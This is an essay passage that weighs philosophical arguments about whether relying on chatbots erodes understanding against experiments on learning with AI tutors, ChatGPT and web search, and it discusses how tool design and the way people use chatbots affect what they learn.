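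Many of Magnus's problems don't arise with forecasts. Events show which forecasts were right, so nobody has to judge an answer by its style, and anyone can look up the record. Suppose someone with no training in economics wants to know whether interest rates will rise. If the bots' record matches the professionals', this person would do about as well believing either, and adjusting the forecast to suit their own hunches would probably make it worse. If it's responsible to defer to the professionals, it is hard to see why it would be irresponsible to defer to the bots. People who insist on working things out for themselves will then be wrong more often, and on a medical question that could harm their health.

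A record like this covers only the bots that took part, which may not include the chatbot a person uses, and only the subjects on which someone has recorded their performance. Schneider also points out that when a company updates a model, evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. If the new version is better, somebody relying on the old figures would trust it too little. These limits are reasons to keep better and more frequent records, but they don't show that deference is wrong where the records are good.

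Lynch could accept all this and still say that the person asking about interest rates has only received a number. If the bots put the chance of a rise at 30%, the person doesn't know which news would change that estimate and can only ask again next month. That is good enough for most of us. Lynch's argument is more convincing about questions that no later event will settle, such as whether to become a nurse or how much a country should tax inheritance. A Metaculus tournament can't score answers to those questions, because the answers depend partly on what the person or the citizens care about.

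### Extending the mind or replacing its work

The philosopher Andy Clark rejects the idea that people lose something whenever a tool takes over part of their thinking. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), he and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes down what he learns in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there. They argued that the notebook counts as part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for other people. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies this view to generative AI. He argues that humans have always built thinking systems that include tools, and that doing so is part of our nature. One of his examples is the board game Go, in which people began to play more original moves after AI programs had surpassed the best human players, and weren't just copying the programs.

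Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, is also hopeful about science, but sets a stricter condition. Stuart argues that AI increases human understanding when people use its abilities to improve their own skills. The Go players meet this condition. Someone who asked a program for every move would play even better, but without learning anything. Lynch and Stuart would ask what the player can do, whereas Clark's general view could lead us to count the player and the program as one excellent thinker.

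Clark's theory is also in tension with Lynch's warning. Otto's notebook counted as part of his mind partly because he automatically believed what he found in it, so the more a chatbot resembles the notebook, the more its user is doing what Lynch fears. Heersmink and colleagues face the same problem in chatbot design. A good tool drops out of its user's attention, as a hammer does for an experienced carpenter, but they want chatbots to do this less so that people will stop and think about the answers. Clark could reply that we trust our own memories automatically and are no worse for it. But Otto wrote the address down himself when he had some reason to believe it, and most people who accept a chatbot's answer have never been in that position.

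Defenders of chatbots can also point out that the complaint is old. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful and give them "the appearance of wisdom, not its reality". In an essay for Templeton Ideas, the philosopher Elay Shech notes the irony that we know of this warning only because Plato wrote it down. Socrates was probably right that people would memorise less, but few of us would give up writing to remember more.

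Lynch can answer that readers of a book still have to do most of the thinking. They have to follow the argument, notice where it fails and decide what they make of it, whereas a chatbot will do all of that on request. Heersmink and colleagues describe a similar shift in writing. A word processor helps a person compose a text, but a chatbot composes the whole text from a short request. If that's right, the fact that writing turned out well is little reason to expect the same of chatbots.

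Shech thinks that chatbots may even fix what Socrates disliked about writing, that a text can't answer back. He encourages students to ask a chatbot for its reasons, demand sources, and have it attack their own views. Shech also believes that Plato often gave Socrates mediocre arguments on purpose, so that some readers would be satisfied and move on while the more philosophical ones objected and dug deeper. People can treat a chatbot's answers in either way too. Lynch is worried about those who move on, and no philosophical argument can establish how many of them there are.

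## Experiments on chatbot use, learning and understanding

Lynch's claim that "we know more facts; but we understand less" is partly a prediction about how people would do on a test. Suppose one group learns about tetracycline from a chatbot and another learns about it some other way, and researchers then question both groups with no chatbot available. Asking whether it's safe to take the drug with milk would test recall, and asking why it isn't would test explanation. Asking about calcium tablets, which nobody had mentioned, would test whether people can apply what they learned to a new problem. If Lynch is right, the chatbot users should do at least as well as the others on recall but worse on explanation and on the new problem.

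Lynch would be wrong about chatbot users if they did better on every measure, and he would be understating the harm if they did worse on every measure, including recall. Few researchers have tested recall and explanation separately, so most of the experiments test only part of his claim.

### Chatbots compared with web search

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared chatbots with search engines, the technology Lynch was worried about in 2016. Their *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. In the basic design, which Melumad describes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, participants used either ChatGPT or an ordinary Google search to learn about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice for a friend. The ChatGPT users felt they had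 learned less. They also put less effort into their advice, which was shorter and more generic and contained fewer facts. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing where it came from. According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), they found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

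The difference remained when Melumad and Yun showed both groups the same facts, which suggests that it wasn't simply due to the Google users seeing more information. It also remained when about 800 people used a version of ChatGPT that included links to web pages in its answers. Only about one in four of them clicked on a link, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*. This is discouraging for Heersmink and colleagues, who want chatbots to show their sources so that people will think about the answers.

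The finding that people learn less when a chatbot combines the information for them gives Lynch some support. But the advice participants wrote may reflect effort more than understanding. Someone who understood gardening well could still write three dull sentences about it, especially since participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. Lynch also says that chatbot users know more facts, which the results don't show. And the people who learned more were using Google, which Lynch had criticized for making us passive.

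### Practising with a chatbot

Other researchers have used tests with right and wrong answers. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practising mathematics. Some used a plain chatbot running on GPT-4, some used a tutoring version that gave teacher-written hints and held back the solution, and some had neither. Compared with students who had neither, those with the plain chatbot did 48% better during practice, and those with the tutoring version did 127% better. But on an exam taken without AI, the students who had used the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had one. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, but its users' advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

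Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested something closer to what Lynch means by understanding. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and could search the web. Half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on the ideas behind Trio, what pieces of code do, and identifying errors in code.

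The programmers with the assistant scored about four points lower on the 27-point quiz and weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three instead of one, and had to work out how to fix them. To find a fault, a programmer has to grasp which parts of the code depend on which, so this result is some of the best evidence for Lynch's view. But it doesn't show that the AI users knew more facts, because the quiz wasn't designed to test plain recall.

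Lynch also says that people become less reflective and creative as they rely on AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, looked for a related change by measuring whether people give up. They ran three randomised trials with 1,222 people in total. Some participants solved problems with help from GPT-5, which already had the solutions, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then took the assistant away without warning and set three more problems.

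In the better controlled of two trials on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the others. In a trial on reading comprehension, the AI users solved 76%, against 89%, and skipped 8% of the problems, against 1%. The AI users also skipped significantly more problems in the first trial on fractions, but not in the better controlled one. These results give some support to Turner's fear that people who offload their thinking will lose perseverance. But each session lasted only about a quarter of an hour, and the final problems came immediately after people lost access to the AI. They may have been annoyed for a few minutes at losing it, without having changed in any lasting way.

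Experiments don't always find a harmful effect. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proof in which 153 students got access to AI help either earlier or later. Those with earlier access scored about 2.6 points higher on homework. On the next exam, taken without AI, they averaged 70 and the others 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Teachers could no longer use homework scores to tell who would do better without AI, but there was no clear sign that the students with earlier access had learned less.

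### Experiments in which AI users learned more

Kestin and colleagues got much better results in a Harvard physics course, where they compared lessons at home with a GPT-4 tutor against active-learning classes, in which students work on problems instead of just listening. Students learned about twice as much with the tutor, according to the research notes in *LLM education*. They also took less time and felt more engaged and motivated, according to the summary in *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning*. This was a demanding comparison because active learning is an effective way to teach physics. *LLM education* raises the question of whether students at home could have used ChatGPT on the test that followed the lesson.

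In *StudentBench*, Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing people without help. Their 2,383 participants answered questions like those on the GRE, an admissions test for American graduate schools. They then spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test. People with AI tutors improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched videos, and by about as much as people with human tutors. The AI tutors were general-purpose models with simple instructions to plan a lesson around the person's mistakes and set practice problems. The second test had new questions, so people can't have improved just by remembering answers. But some of the improvement may have come from better test-taking technique, and the researchers didn't check whether it lasted.

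In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) tested ordinary ChatGPT by giving 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI, mostly ChatGPT running on GPT-4o, did better on a test immediately afterwards, which they were meant to take without help. They scored about seven percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56%. Some of this advantage came from cheating, since more students in the AI group broke the rules during the test. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group still scored about four points higher, and graders gave somewhat higher marks to the essays this group wrote without AI. Chance could explain both of these later differences.

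The tests covered both facts and mechanisms, and the essays asked students to analyse how ideas were related. If the gains are real, these students didn't learn facts at the expense of understanding. The result isn't unusual. Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other experiments that tested people without AI and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 58th percentile.

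However, everyone in their experiment had the same 35 minutes, and students who saved time on writing spent more time reading and searching. At home, they could have stopped early. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Cosyn and Kurd-Misto (2026) found signs that many students do. They used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, to compare word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, with problems that require work on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning from the word problems fell by 27%. It fell by 31% for high school students and didn't detectably change for ten- and eleven-year-olds. The researchers conclude that students also built less knowledge. They infer chatbot use from the kind of problem and the date, so their evidence about causes is weaker than a randomised trial's, but it covers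 years of real schoolwork.

### The technology, its design and its users

The technology alone can't explain these results, because the same models helped in some experiments and did harm in others. The plain chatbot in Turkey and the physics tutor at Harvard both ran on GPT-4, while the programmers' assistant and the undergraduates' ChatGPT both ran on GPT-4o.

The design of an AI tool clearly affects learning. In the Turkish experiment, the plain and tutoring versions used the same model, but the tutoring version, which held back solutions, did much less harm. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, in which researchers steered some people towards using an AI tool to learn instead of letting it do the work. In four of them, those people later scored higher on tests. In one of the other two, students who received written guidance pasted fewer questions into the chatbot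 but did no better on their exams.

How people use a chatbot seems to matter too. In the better controlled trial on fractions, participants who said they had mainly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had never had the AI. Among the programmers, those who handed all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz, while those who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. The highest average, 86%, came from people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood, but only two people did this. Programmers who typed out the AI's code by hand did no better than those who pasted it.

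But these people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start. This problem is worse in surveys. In a study of more than 650 people, described in The Baffler's *Think Nothing of It*, Michael Gerlich (2025) found that frequent users of AI tools tended to be worse at critical thinking, and attributed this to cognitive offloading. Offloading could well be the cause, but people who dislike hard thinking may also turn to AI more often, or something else, such as age or education, may affect both. A correlation can't separate these explanations, whereas the randomised experiments can at least show what difference access to AI made.

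The results fit Lynch's 2017 account of understanding better than they fit his general warning about AI. On that account, people who ask a chatbot for explanations and work through them should learn, and they generally do. The share of people who used chatbots this way differed between the studies. In the fractions trial, 61% of the participants with access to the AI mainly asked for answers. Among the undergraduates who used ChatGPT, only 9% just had it do the work, 61% used it to help them learn, and most of the rest did both. One likely reason for the difference is that the undergraduates could win money for good scores, while the people solving fractions earned the same whatever they did. If so, Lynch's warning applies mostly to people who have no particular reason to learn, which probably includes most of us when we ask a chatbot a passing question.

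### Redesigning chatbots

Woodruff and Hewitt propose a more ambitious change in *Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026). They argue that a language model's output isn't knowledge, because the model can't reflect on or commit itself to what it produces, yet people often treat the output as authoritative. They want developers to build a "Knowledge-Building Partner", an AI system that supports people's inquiries without claiming authority. It could suggest hypotheses and find patterns, but the person would decide what to believe. Lynch counts what people learn from chatbots as knowledge, but he could still accept this division of labour, because people can learn from something that has no knowledge itself, as they learn the temperature from a thermometer.

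Woodruff and Hewitt set out requirements for the prompts, the system and the model, and suggest judging the result partly by analysing users' conversations and testing how rationally the users think. They don't report a trial, so nobody can yet say whether people would think more for themselves with such a partner. The nearest evidence comes from simpler tools, such as the tutoring version in Turkey. The Baffler describes another, Socratic Mind, which answers students' questions with further questions and improved the quality of their work in an online computer science course.

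Such tools help only if people use them, and people can usually switch to an ordinary chatbot easily. In an early pilot of the programming study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About a quarter still did so after more explicit warnings. Liu and colleagues therefore call measures like question-asking chatbots "band-aids" and want companies to build AI that considers users' long-term abilities as well as their immediate satisfaction.

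### What researchers haven't measured

*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), by Cruces and colleagues, is the experiment that comes closest to separating knowledge of facts from understanding. Participants worked on a business problem with or without AI, then explained its root cause to an imaginary boss without help. Separate questions tested whether they could interpret a figure and remember a fact. Contractor and Reyes report that less educated adults kept some of their gains from AI, which isn't what Lynch would predict. But more researchers would have to score recall and explanation separately before anyone could say how often people can do one but not the other.

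Nobody knows much about effects over years either, because most of the tests came within minutes or days. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed undergraduates for seven weeks and found that lasting learning depended on how the students organised later practice with AI. All the participants had started with AI, so the study can't show how they would have done without it. The chatbots in a ten-year study will be out of date by the time it ends, but that may matter less than it seems, since *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference between older and newer versions of the models.

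The largest gap concerns responsibility for belief, though a few results are related to it. Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT felt less ownership of them, and many couldn't quote a single passage accurately. But someone can disown an essay and still take responsibility for their beliefs about its subject. *The calculator analogy* reports that a large 2025 meta-analysis found positive effects on students' autonomy and agency, but these were smaller and more fragile than the effects on their knowledge and skills. Contractor and Reyes found that students with access to AI judged fairly accurately how much it had helped them. Those without access thought it would have raised their scores by 25 percentage points, about six times the actual effect.

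To test responsibility directly, researchers could have a chatbot give people a plausible falsehood and see who checks it, who can say why they believe it, and who drops it after a correction. They could also study choices about careers and politics, which, unlike fractions and computer code, usually don't have right answers that an examiner can mark.
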